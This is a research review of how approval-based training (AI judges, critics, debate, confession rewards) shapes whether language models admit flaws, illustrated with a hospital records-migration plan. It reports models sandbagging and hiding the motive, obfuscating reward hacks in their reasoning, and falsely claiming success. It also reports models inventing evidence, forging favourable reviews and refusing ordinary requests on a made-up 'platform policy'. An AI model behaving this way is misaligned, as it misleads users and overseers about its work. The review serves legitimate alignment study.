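Ben-Porath and colleagues took their treatment of withholding from Dye (1985), who studied what happens when an observer can't tell whether a silent party has any information. Suppose half of all proposers never ran the rollback test and so have no report. A missing report could then mean that the proposer skipped the test or is hiding a score of 40 or 60. The average across this group is about 63, so a proposer with a 40 gains 23 points by withholding its report and one with a 60 gains 3. A proposer with no report scores, on average, 7 points less than its plan deserves. If only one proposer in ten lacks a report, proposers with a 60 disclose it, but those with a 40 still hide theirs because a missing report earns 49.

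A critic doesn't necessarily make an agent disclose bad results. In Ben-Porath and colleagues' model, the agent hides any result worse than what the observer would assume if the agent stayed silent, unless the critic is certain to have proof. The observer reacts to bad evidence the same way no matter who shows it, so the agent isn't treated more leniently for disclosing it first.

Language models create this kind of doubt because a proposer's failure to mention the rollback may be an oversight. Developers can remove some of the doubt by requiring every plan to include a rollback test. The judge can then count a missing test report against the plan. This works only for flaws the developers anticipated.

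People may not treat silence as bad news even when they have good reason to. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what senders withheld unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. In the rollback example, if a judge scores a missing report at 55 instead of 40, the proposer with the worst result gains 15 points by withholding it.

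The receivers were people playing a simple game, and an AI judge could be more or less suspicious than they were. Feedback is still a concern for debate training, because Kenton and colleagues used a fixed judge. Such a judge never learns what the proposer withheld in earlier attempts, while the proposer gets a score after every attempt and can learn how the judge reacts. A critic could partly make up for this by pointing out that the plan contains no rollback test, even without knowing the result.

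A short weaknesses section can leave even a fully skeptical judge unaware of a serious flaw. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favorable facts up to that limit, and the buyer assumes that anything unreported is no better than the worst fact reported. If the hospital's judge has time for two items, the proposer will report the training costs and the delay. The judge will infer that the unreported third item is at least as bad as the delay, but won't learn that the hospital could lose patients' records.

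## The case that admissions depend on details the reward leaves open

Both arguments so far assume that an admission changes the score. In the hospital example, the judge reads the weaknesses paragraph and approves the plan a little more or less often because of it. But in a lot of training, the reward doesn't depend on how a model reports its failures. A program checks whether the final answer is right, and a wrong answer gets no reward whether or not the model admits the error. On the third view, two copies of a model trained this way can learn the task equally well and still develop very different habits of admitting failure.

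### What happens to a behavior the reward ignores

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula for how training changes traits that the reward doesn't target. The change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with reinforcement, so a trait spreads if it tends to appear in the outputs that training makes more likely. Biologists call this the Price equation and use it to describe how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next.

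Suppose a model attempts the same puzzle eight times. It succeeds twice and fails six times, and it admits four of the failures. A success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and the algorithm credits each attempt with its reward minus the group's average of 0.25. Each success then gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, whether or not the model admits the failure. Across all eight attempts, admissions correlate with low reward (the covariance is −0.125) because only failed attempts contain them. Among the six failures, the covariance is zero because every failure earns the same reward.

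So once an attempt has failed, the reward does not systematically favor an admission over silence. But training adjusts the model after every small batch of samples, and chance affects which endings appear in each batch. Geneticists call the equivalent process drift, in which a trait that has no effect on survival can spread to a whole population or disappear by chance.

### Twenty copies of one model

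Feng and colleagues provide the main evidence. In their arithmetic task, Countdown, the model must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals a given target. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which is tiny by current standards. They first trained it on 1,000 examples, 135 of which ended with an accurate report of failure, so that it would already be in the habit of admitting failure when reinforcement learning began. They then trained it for 300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. They ran this second stage 20 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the puzzles and the sampling of the model's answers.

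The 20 resulting models solved the test puzzles in 34.0% to 49.0% of attempts and admitted 25.7% to 90.3% of their failures. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (about −0.03).

The average rate of admission changed little, from 67.7% before reinforcement learning to 62.8% after, with ten models above the starting rate and ten below. The standard deviation across runs grew from 6.1 percentage points at step 15 to 18.5 at step 300, and a model's rank halfway through training poorly predicted its rank at the end. This is roughly what drift would produce. A reward that penalized admissions should have lowered the rate in most runs.

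Some of the models that didn't admit failure falsely claimed success, which is worse than staying silent. In one answer, the model said it had reached the target of 10 and "verified" it, then submitted 18 − 5 − 3 + 5, which equals 15 and uses the 5 twice. False claims like this made up between 9% and 28% of failures, depending on the run. The reward didn't favor them over honest reports of failure, since both earned zero.

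Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, a path-finding task and a different training algorithm:

| Model and task | Runs | Failures admitted | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 20 | 25.7–90.3% | 34.0–49.0% |
| OLMo-2-1B, arithmetic | 20 | 7.2–90.3% | 37.5–49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0.0–98.6% | 46.0–61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 19 | 0.0–77.0% | 15.0–56.1% |
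| Qwen2.5-32B, arithmetic, with an instruction to report failure | 8 | 5.6–62.8% | 30.2–61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic, different algorithm | 8 | 67.3–81.4% | 22.7–26.3% |

The larger models also varied a lot in puzzle-solving skill, so they are weaker evidence that admissions vary when skill doesn't. The different algorithm produced a much narrower range, and small tests with Gemma and Phi models (three runs each) didn't show the same large spread.

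Part of the spread also comes from how the models worded their admissions. The main measure searched for phrases such as "unable to find" and "closest," and it missed some admissions that a human reader recognized. When Feng and colleagues pooled all their broader measures, the standard deviation for the main experiment fell from 18.5 points to 11.3. Models with the same training still differed widely, but the most extreme figures probably exaggerate the difference.

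### Rounding errors and blank lines

Changing the seed changes many things at once, so Feng and colleagues also tested a much smaller change. They fixed the seed and the data and varied only how the computer split each step's 32 answers into batches. Mathematically, the split makes no difference to the model's update, but computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Across six ways of splitting the answers, admissions ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%, while the solve rate stayed between 32.7% and 46.3%. Repeating the same split gave exactly the same result in all five attempts.

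It's hard to see how any account based on incentives could explain why the six models differed so much in admitting mistakes, since they all faced the same reward and the same puzzles. A reader who compared only the most and least forthcoming models would have been sure that someone had trained one of them to hide its mistakes.

The same instability appears in behavior unrelated to failure. Feng and colleagues trained the model to say "Thanks for the question" in some answers, with no rule for when. After reinforcement learning, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

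In another test, Feng and colleagues inserted only the paragraph break that the model had learned to write before admitting failure. Admissions became more frequent and more consistent from run to run. Adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong didn't make them more consistent. A model that admits nothing may therefore lack a cue to start the report, although this test can't show whether it had noticed its mistake. The "Weaknesses" heading in the hospital plan supplies such a cue. It probably determines whether the model admits any flaws, but it leaves open which ones.

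### Blame, and a penalty that steadies admissions

The way the training assigned credit did work against admissions. The algorithm assigns credit to an answer as a whole, so if the answer fails, every word in it is penalized, including a truthful sentence at the end saying that it failed. Feng and colleagues found that this penalized the failure report in all 517 relevant groups of attempts. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, exempting the report from the penalty raised admissions by an average of 19 percentage points.

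That doesn't explain why the runs vary so much, though it seems to be a simple explanation for silence. Follow-up experiments with up to 20 pairs didn't show that shielding reliably made the runs more alike. Removing the blame for failure entirely left much of the variation and made the models worse at the task. Silent endings to failed answers get blamed too, which may be why the average rate of admission fell so little.

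Feng and colleagues had more success with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, applied only to failed answers in the correct format. With the 1.5B model, the standard deviation of admissions fell from 18.9 points to 8.9, and the models solved somewhat fewer puzzles. Slower learning explains part of the drop in standard deviation, because runs without the penalty had a standard deviation of 13.9 points at the same level of skill. On the path-finding task, the penalty lowered the solve rate by about 8 points. With the 7B model, the solve rate rose by 6.9 points and the share of failures admitted rose from 52% to 84%, but this result comes from one model on one task.

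The penalty preserves whatever the starting model did. If that model already left the rollback problem out of its weaknesses paragraph, the penalty would presumably make it do so more reliably. Rewarding the admission is more direct. In Feng and colleagues' programming tasks, it increased reporting while the model still produced some reports, but not after they had disappeared from its samples, because there were none to reward.

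These models had no judge to persuade and no critic to answer. A failed Countdown answer has only one flaw to admit, so a model can't admit a small flaw while omitting a large one. The experiments show what happens to an admission when the reward ignores it, but they can't show what would happen if a judge read it.

### A separate reward for confessing

Developers could reward a model for admitting its plan's weaknesses, but if the same score also covers the plan itself, revealing a serious flaw may lower the score more than honesty raises it. OpenAI's confession scheme avoids this by rewarding the confession separately from the main answer, and only for honesty. Barak and colleagues compare it to an anonymous tip line where people can turn themselves in.

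Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is still the easiest way to earn the confession reward, though they accept that a model that can fool the first judge might fool the confession judge as well. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The task reward then favors the trick. In the confession, denying the trick might also work 50% of the time. But a model that used the trick can show exactly how it worked, and if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing earns more than denying.

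This relies on confessions being easy to check. A judge can verify one specific fault more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults, and the more blatant the cheating, the better the evidence the model can offer.

One experiment tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words. It learned to put labels such as "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became worse at catching violations as training went on. The same weak judge also graded the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The judge couldn't reliably find a miscounted sentence by itself, but it could confirm one when the confession pointed it out.

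That is good evidence about confessions that must address a known requirement, but weaker evidence about omissions. A confession that admits the two-week delay and the training costs would pass the same kind of check, because both statements are true and easy to verify. To mark it down, the judge would have to notice that the rollback was missing. The format helps a little, since the model must list the objectives a good answer should have met, assess each one, and note any uncertainties. But Barak and colleagues concede that a model might confess honestly to what people ask about while leaving out things nobody thought to ask.

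To see what the training changed, they had another model sort confessions into five categories. In its confession, the model could:

- name an objective and say that the answer failed it because of the bad behavior;
- mention the bad behavior somewhere, but not as the cause of a failed objective;
- discuss the bad behavior and say it was unsure whether it had occurred;
- not discuss the bad behavior;
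- claim that the bad behavior had not occurred.

If the bad behavior occurred, only a confession in the first category counts as good. Training made such confessions considerably more common, mostly replacing statements of uncertainty. It had little effect when the behavior hadn't occurred, because even before training the model usually denied the behavior or didn't mention it.

This coding separates admitting a fact from admitting that it matters. A weaknesses paragraph that mentioned lost records only "as in any migration" would belong in the second category, even though it states the fact.

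### Admitting the wrong answers but not the reason

Confession training seemed to worsen results on one evaluation, which tested for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The model learned that the developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to get questions wrong. After training, fewer of its confessions about sandbagging fell into the first category. Barak and colleagues read the confessions that fell short and consider most of them borderline, because the model admitted to submitting incorrect answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

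"Borderline" is a fair code for the confession, but the confession leaves out the motive, which is the important part. Anyone with an answer key can see that the answers are wrong. A developer deciding whether to trust the model's test scores would also need to know the motive, because it distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary mistakes. The hospital paragraph similarly includes admissions about the delay and the training costs but omits the rollback.

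The incentive is different, though, because admitting the motive wouldn't have reduced the reward for the main answer. The confession format may explain the omission, since it calls for a report on whether the answer met its objectives, and "the answers were wrong" already covers that. Barak and colleagues' argument suggests another explanation. If training favors whatever the judge can easily verify, a model will learn to admit wrong answers sooner than motives, which are much harder to prove. The confession would then be a mild form of strategic concession, selected for its effect on the confession judge. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right by reading the confessions, but they might be able to by giving the judge better evidence of motive and seeing whether the confessions change.

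A confession channel for plans would also have to stay separate from the plan's reward in training. If the judge reads the confession before scoring the hospital plan, a damaging confession lowers the plan's score, and training again discourages such confessions.

### Pressure on what a model writes about its shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often reveals things the answer doesn't. If training scores the reasoning as well as the answer, a model may get a higher reward by writing less about its shortcuts.

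Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put this kind of pressure on the reasoning. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention at all rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

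If those features are a reasonable guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone relying on the 61% drop would have concluded that the problem was going away.

The run was small and not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. The comparison doesn't show that the pressure caused the extra hacking, which might have increased anyway. According to a passage in thezvi's post *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it deliberately avoids this kind of pressure by not training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning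 or using their output as a training signal.

Written reasoning differs from an admission addressed to a judge, but similar pressure could lead a model to drop the sentence about the rollback from its weaknesses paragraph without fixing the flaw in the plan.

### One paragraph under several pressures

In these cases, admissions varied widely from run to run when they did not affect the reward. They became rarer when they were discouraged, although the conduct continued, and more common when they were rewarded, at least where the judge could check them. A judge who scores a plan and its weaknesses together may reward some admissions, discourage others and ignore the rest within one paragraph, because admitting a flaw affects approval differently depending on the flaw.

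*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how much a behavior will change during reinforcement learning from how common it is beforehand and how much advantage it has under the reward, measured in standard deviations of the scores. In the earlier voting example, scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. Leaving out the rollback gained the proposer 6 points of approval, an advantage of about 0.35 standard deviations, while conceding the training costs gained 0.8 points, or about 0.05. Reinforcement learning should therefore select for leaving out the rollback, while how often the proposer admits the training costs would be much closer to drifting at random.

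This gives the third view its own prediction. If developers trained the same proposer many times, nearly all the copies should leave out the rollback, but they should differ in whether they mention the training costs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and such measurements could distinguish the omission that nearly all copies share from the admission that varies between them.

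How much of the paragraph can vary by chance depends on the judge. In Guo's experiment, deleting the limitations from a paper barely changed the ratings that AI models gave it. If the judge's ratings change that little, and no critic exposes what the proposer omits, even the admission about the rollback could appear or disappear by chance. The result of comparing one proposer trained with a critic and one trained without could then depend only on the random seed.

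## Whether optimizing for approval teaches persuasion instead of correctness

The three views disagree about how approval training affects a model's answers in general, not just its admissions. If training makes a model more convincing without making it right more often, its admissions will probably also serve to persuade, as the self-serving view holds. If being right is the surest way to win approval, honest admissions are more likely. On the third view, the result depends on details of the training setup. The experiments on this question used a judge but no critic, and none measured admissions, so they are evidence about single-player training and the problem a critic would have to solve.

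### Where the claim comes from

Wen and colleagues trained models on two tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The model had to pick one of two possible answers to each question and argue for it. In the second, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems, and a program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

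The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of answers and arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. Because evaluators in a pilot checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, the reward went to any program that passed the two easiest tests. The correlation between this measure and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

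After training, 35 freelancers judged the reading answers and 10 students judged the programs, within the limits of three and ten minutes. Correctness had barely improved, but approval had risen:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
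| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's best-known figures, increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in false positives, are the percentage-point differences in the first and last rows. Carelessness doesn't explain the increases, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

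In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. Correctness improved, and evaluators' false positives rose much less. On the reading task, the model's explanations were often so unconvincing that evaluators chose "unsure." Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Which tactics count as framing

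The reading model invented evidence even before this training, but its inventions became more convincing afterward. In one answer about open-access publishing, it supported the wrong option with invented quotations about billions of dollars added to national economies, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. It also quoted real sentences that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments became more consistent, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

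The trained programming model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. One that did passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their few tests.

Inventing evidence goes beyond favorable framing because it changes the stated facts. Quoting only the helpful sentences is paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The more consistent arguments are closer to framing, at least when they present the same evidence for the same wrong answer more smoothly. Tangled code can also work like framing, because two programs can do the same thing while the error is much harder to find in one of them. An obscure description of the rollback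 would have the same effect.

None of the reported tactics is a concession. The model had to choose an answer and defend it, but it didn't have to say what might be wrong with that choice. Selective quotation depends on leaving things out, so a model that learned it might also learn to admit flaws selectively, but this experiment can't show that.

### Stories that neither model could read

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious problems in the code behind the reading results. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they object that this experiment left the model with little to learn besides misleading them.

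The code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o judged that it didn't in about 86–88% of examples. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check quotations against the story.

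When they reran the original code, the trained models each picked the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A model that always picks the same letter can raise its reward only by improving its arguments.

They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, this time giving both the model and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. But they had also switched to Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 can't handle such long inputs, and had rewritten the prompts so that the model reasoned before it answered.

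To separate these changes, they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories and the reward model that saw no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text mattered. But the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, disappeared. This conflicts with their summary, which attributes that pattern entirely to the missing text. The new model or prompts must have helped eliminate it.

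Chandna and colleagues count a training run as reward hacking only if accuracy also falls. The original paper mainly found that people approved more wrong answers while accuracy hardly changed, so a run could have that result without meeting their definition. They recruited no human evaluators, so they can't say whether their corrected model would have misled anyone.

They also reran only one of the three setups, and did not repeat the programming experiment. That experiment's code cut about 35% of the prompts short and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. They would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the experiment's effect.

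The original authors told Chandna and colleagues that they had deliberately made the supervision flawed. The reward model judged without seeing the story, to imitate people who have too little time to check a long text. Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions this choice, but its appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them.

This is a fair defense of using a weak judge, although this reward model couldn't look up even one suspicious quotation, as a hurried reader still can. The defense also doesn't justify shortening the story for the model that had to answer. The original authors note that training software often cuts long inputs, which may be true, but a model that isn't given the evidence has little chance of learning the answer, however good its judge is. Some learning must have been possible, since correctness improved in the control experiment,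 presumably with the same shortened stories.

The reading experiment is therefore good evidence only about the narrow case where the model could rarely work out the answer and the judge could never check it. In that case, training made the model more persuasive, even to people who had the story in front of them. The programming result has held up better, partly because nobody has tried to correct it. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of many other studies of humanlike misbehavior in models, and argue that these studies are too weak a basis for critical safety decisions.

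### A model that judges its own arithmetic

Mathematics avoids some of these problems, because every question is complete and has one right answer. In the main experiment of *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, answered each grade-school math problem four times. The model then judged its own answers without seeing the correct one, and training made the answers it accepted more likely and those it rejected less likely. Zhou separately checked the answers against the correct ones and kept the results out of training.

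After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on new problems rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The trained model's wrong answers that passed were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the pass rate and accuracy stayed about the same and accuracy rose slightly.

Accuracy was so low because Zhou had told the model to answer without working through the problem first. This was deliberate. A judge can wrongly approve only wrong answers, so its pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy. Zhou compared this ceiling with the gap after training in several settings:

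| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, math without reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| 8B model, math without reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4B model, math with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B model, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

Training came very close to the ceiling when the model was usually wrong, but stayed well below it when the model was usually right. This result is more interesting than the ceiling itself, which follows from simple arithmetic and would hold for any judge.

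After training, other judges also approved more of the model's wrong answers. A Llama judge approved 48% of them before training and 57% afterward, although the model had never trained against that judge. A panel that approved an answer only if three judges from different model families agreed went from 44% to 65%. When the panel's verdict was used as the reward, the panel approved 73% of wrong answers after training.

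Making the judge solve the problem first did help. Zhou initially told the judge to recompute the answer independently and reject the trained model's answer if unsure, but the judge still approved 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it approved 1.2%. Both figures are for the same model's answers, so the improvement came entirely from the judge's instructions. The judge could solve 93% of these problems, but seeing the trained model's answer had kept it from using that ability.

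Zhou also used as the reward a version of this judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. The model did not persuade this judge to approve any of roughly 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy at arithmetic stayed about the same.

A judge of the hospital plan could do something similar by listing what might go wrong with a records migration before it reads the "Weaknesses" section. If the list included a failed rollback, comparing it with the section would show that the proposer had left that out. But the method needs a capable judge. On programming problems, writing a solution first made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. A list of weaknesses also can't be matched exactly, and Zhou leaves answers of that kind to future work.

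### Refusals that score well

Most of what people ask a model to write has no single right answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of task with two levels of AI judge. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen judges to reproduce its scores, which ran from 0 to 9. They then trained other models to get high scores from the smaller judges.

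Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Every model trained against these judges learned to score close to 9 with them, while its rating from the upper judge fell. Other small judges reasoned before scoring, and models trained against the better ones earned high ratings from the upper judge as well. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, the improvement no longer looked real.

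In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which personal habits to change to become successful. The trained Llama model refused, claiming that "platform policy" prohibited the request. It then wrote a marker suggesting its response had ended, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct and well explained. Finally, it invented a policy that prohibited almost exactly what the user had asked for. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the 100 outputs they inspected.

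Rewriting the upper judge's instructions to warn against this trick didn't stop it. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, where GPT-4.1 preferred the model's creative writing to a Gemini baseline's about 90% of the time. By that measure, a small Llama model scored higher than several much stronger models.

The model's praise of itself is the opposite of a weaknesses section. The refusal has the form of an admission, since the model openly says that it won't do the task, but the invented policy makes this failure look like good behavior. Although inventing a policy goes beyond favorable framing, the refusal is the closest thing to a strategic concession in these experiments.

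In another version, the judge compared two answers instead of scoring one. The model learned to add requirements to the user's request that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real and mark down the competing answer. A proposer could do the same with a plan by describing the delay and the training costs as the issues that matter most in any migration, which would make a list that left out the rollback look complete.

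The gold standard in this study was an AI judge, so high ratings from it did not prove quality. Liu and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with, but refusing to discuss good habits is clearly unhelpful even without them.

### What carries over to new questions

A persuasive habit matters more if a model also uses it on questions it wasn't trained on. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested whether this happens in 814 training runs with factual questions. Models scored 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for saying "I don't know."

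A judge's mistakes about individual answers had little effect beyond the training questions. When a model answered a training question wrongly, the judge that had trained it was 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to accept the answer. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. This counts against the idea that any error in the judge will make a model generally deceptive.

When the judge favored long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports a similar result for moral dilemmas. A model rewarded for the quality of its arguments, as judged by the model itself, took on the style of language that the judge preferred. It also became more decisive, but it still had problems with sycophancy and with changes in how a dilemma was framed. Wording is therefore one of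 the easier things for a judge to teach, so approval training is likely to produce favorable framing.

A judge's doubts about a whole category of questions also carried over to the model it trained. One strict judge in Yue and Vance's experiments rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The Llama model it trained then answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before. When Yue and Vance blocked that phrase, the model answered 94% of them correctly. Overall accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know" didn't reveal the loss.

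A model could stop admitting weaknesses in the same way. If a judge tended to mark down plans that mentioned lost records, a few examples might be enough for the model to stop mentioning them in any plan, while still acknowledging the risk when asked directly. Counting the weaknesses the model admits might not reveal the change. This is only an analogy, because these models withheld answers to quiz questions and had no plan to defend.

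### When persuasion outpaces correctness

Persuasion has the clearest advantage when the judge can't check what it reads, and making such a judge more skeptical may not help. In Wei and colleagues' mock trials, 73% of the trained prosecutor's arguments to a neutral juror contained fabricated evidence, as did nearly all of its arguments to a juror who started out doubtful. The doubtful juror took more persuading, but the fabrications were no less effective.

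A judge with access to the evidence can still miss errors. Zhou's judge could see the whole problem and usually solve it, but it approved most wrong answers until it had to solve the problem itself. A judge reading the hospital plan has a harder task, since it may have no way to test the rollback.

The outcome also depends on whether the model can become more correct. Chandna and colleagues' model improved once it had the stories, even with a reward model trained on ordinary user votes. When a task is too hard or lacks the necessary information, more persuasive arguments may be the only way to earn more reward. But approval can rise while accuracy falls even on solvable tasks, as it did in the single-player baseline of Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

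Admitting a flaw is different, because a model that already knows about the rollback problem needs no new skill to mention it. Making the task easier to learn won't remove the incentive to leave the problem out, although it may lead to plans with fewer flaws.

Finally, persuasion may appear only after a lot of training. When Liu and colleagues trained models against reasoning judges, the upper judge's ratings rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the models had discovered the refusal strategy. A developer who stopped at step 600 could have missed this strategy. Using larger versions of the judges that scored immediately only delayed the problem.

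Selecting outputs can have the same effect without any training. Zhou had a model write up to 16 programs for each problem and kept one that the judge accepted. With one program, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. With 16, the gap was 59 points, and the chosen programs were hardly any better. A team that generates many drafts of a plan and keeps the one an AI judge rates highest could therefore end up with a weaknesses section selected for approval, even if the model had never learned to write for approval.

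The outcome also depends partly on chance. Zhou repeated the math experiment five times with a larger Gemma model, and the judge's pass rate rose well above its starting level in three runs but not in the other two. So a single training run that looks honest is weak evidence that a setup is safe.

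## What proposers and critics learn when trained against each other

A model trained with only a judge never faces a reply. Kenton and colleagues trained the same model on the same kind of mathematics problems with and without a critic, which makes their experiment the best evidence on what a critic changes. Their proposer, Alice, solved slightly more problems when a critic attacked her answers, and she did not learn a blatant trick that she learned without one. Early in training, the critic, Bob, often admitted that Alice was right, but later he rarely did. Alice never had to write about her own weaknesses, so the experiment is better evidence about the quality of proposals than about candor.

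### Accuracy and the judge's reliability

One model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played both Alice and Bob, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model graded a stronger one. Kenton and colleagues used the known answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

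| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers instead of a judge | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this estimate is overconfident because repeated attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

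The judge's reliability differed more. They measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge approves TP correct answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN correct ones. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that approves 63 of the correct answers and 9 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of about 0.61. If Alice learns to get 24 of the wrong ones approved, the MCC drops to about 0.14, although the judge is still right 69% of the time.

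Without Bob, the MCC fell steadily, and Alice's accuracy declined from its peak while her reward kept rising. With Bob, the MCC was stable for much longer and her accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the extra two points. That seems right, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at the best moment.

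Some of this stability may come from slower learning. Debate training used a quarter of the single-player learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A single-player run slowed in the same way would presumably also take longer to fool the judge. Comparing it with debate would show how much of the benefit comes from Bob.

### A proposer that wrote its own reviews

In single-player training, Alice learned to speak for the judge and the critic. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed.

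One sample solution answers a problem about a boss who adds nine letters to a pile, in order, over the day, and a secretary who always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice assumed that letter 9 would be added next and typed first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary could also have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it could arrive after some of the older letters are done.

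Below her work, Alice wrote a review in which Bob "can't find flaws" and the judge finds her logic clean. She called it an "easy win." The real judge approved the answer, but it explained that letter 9 was typed last, the reverse of what Alice had written, and missed the difference. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

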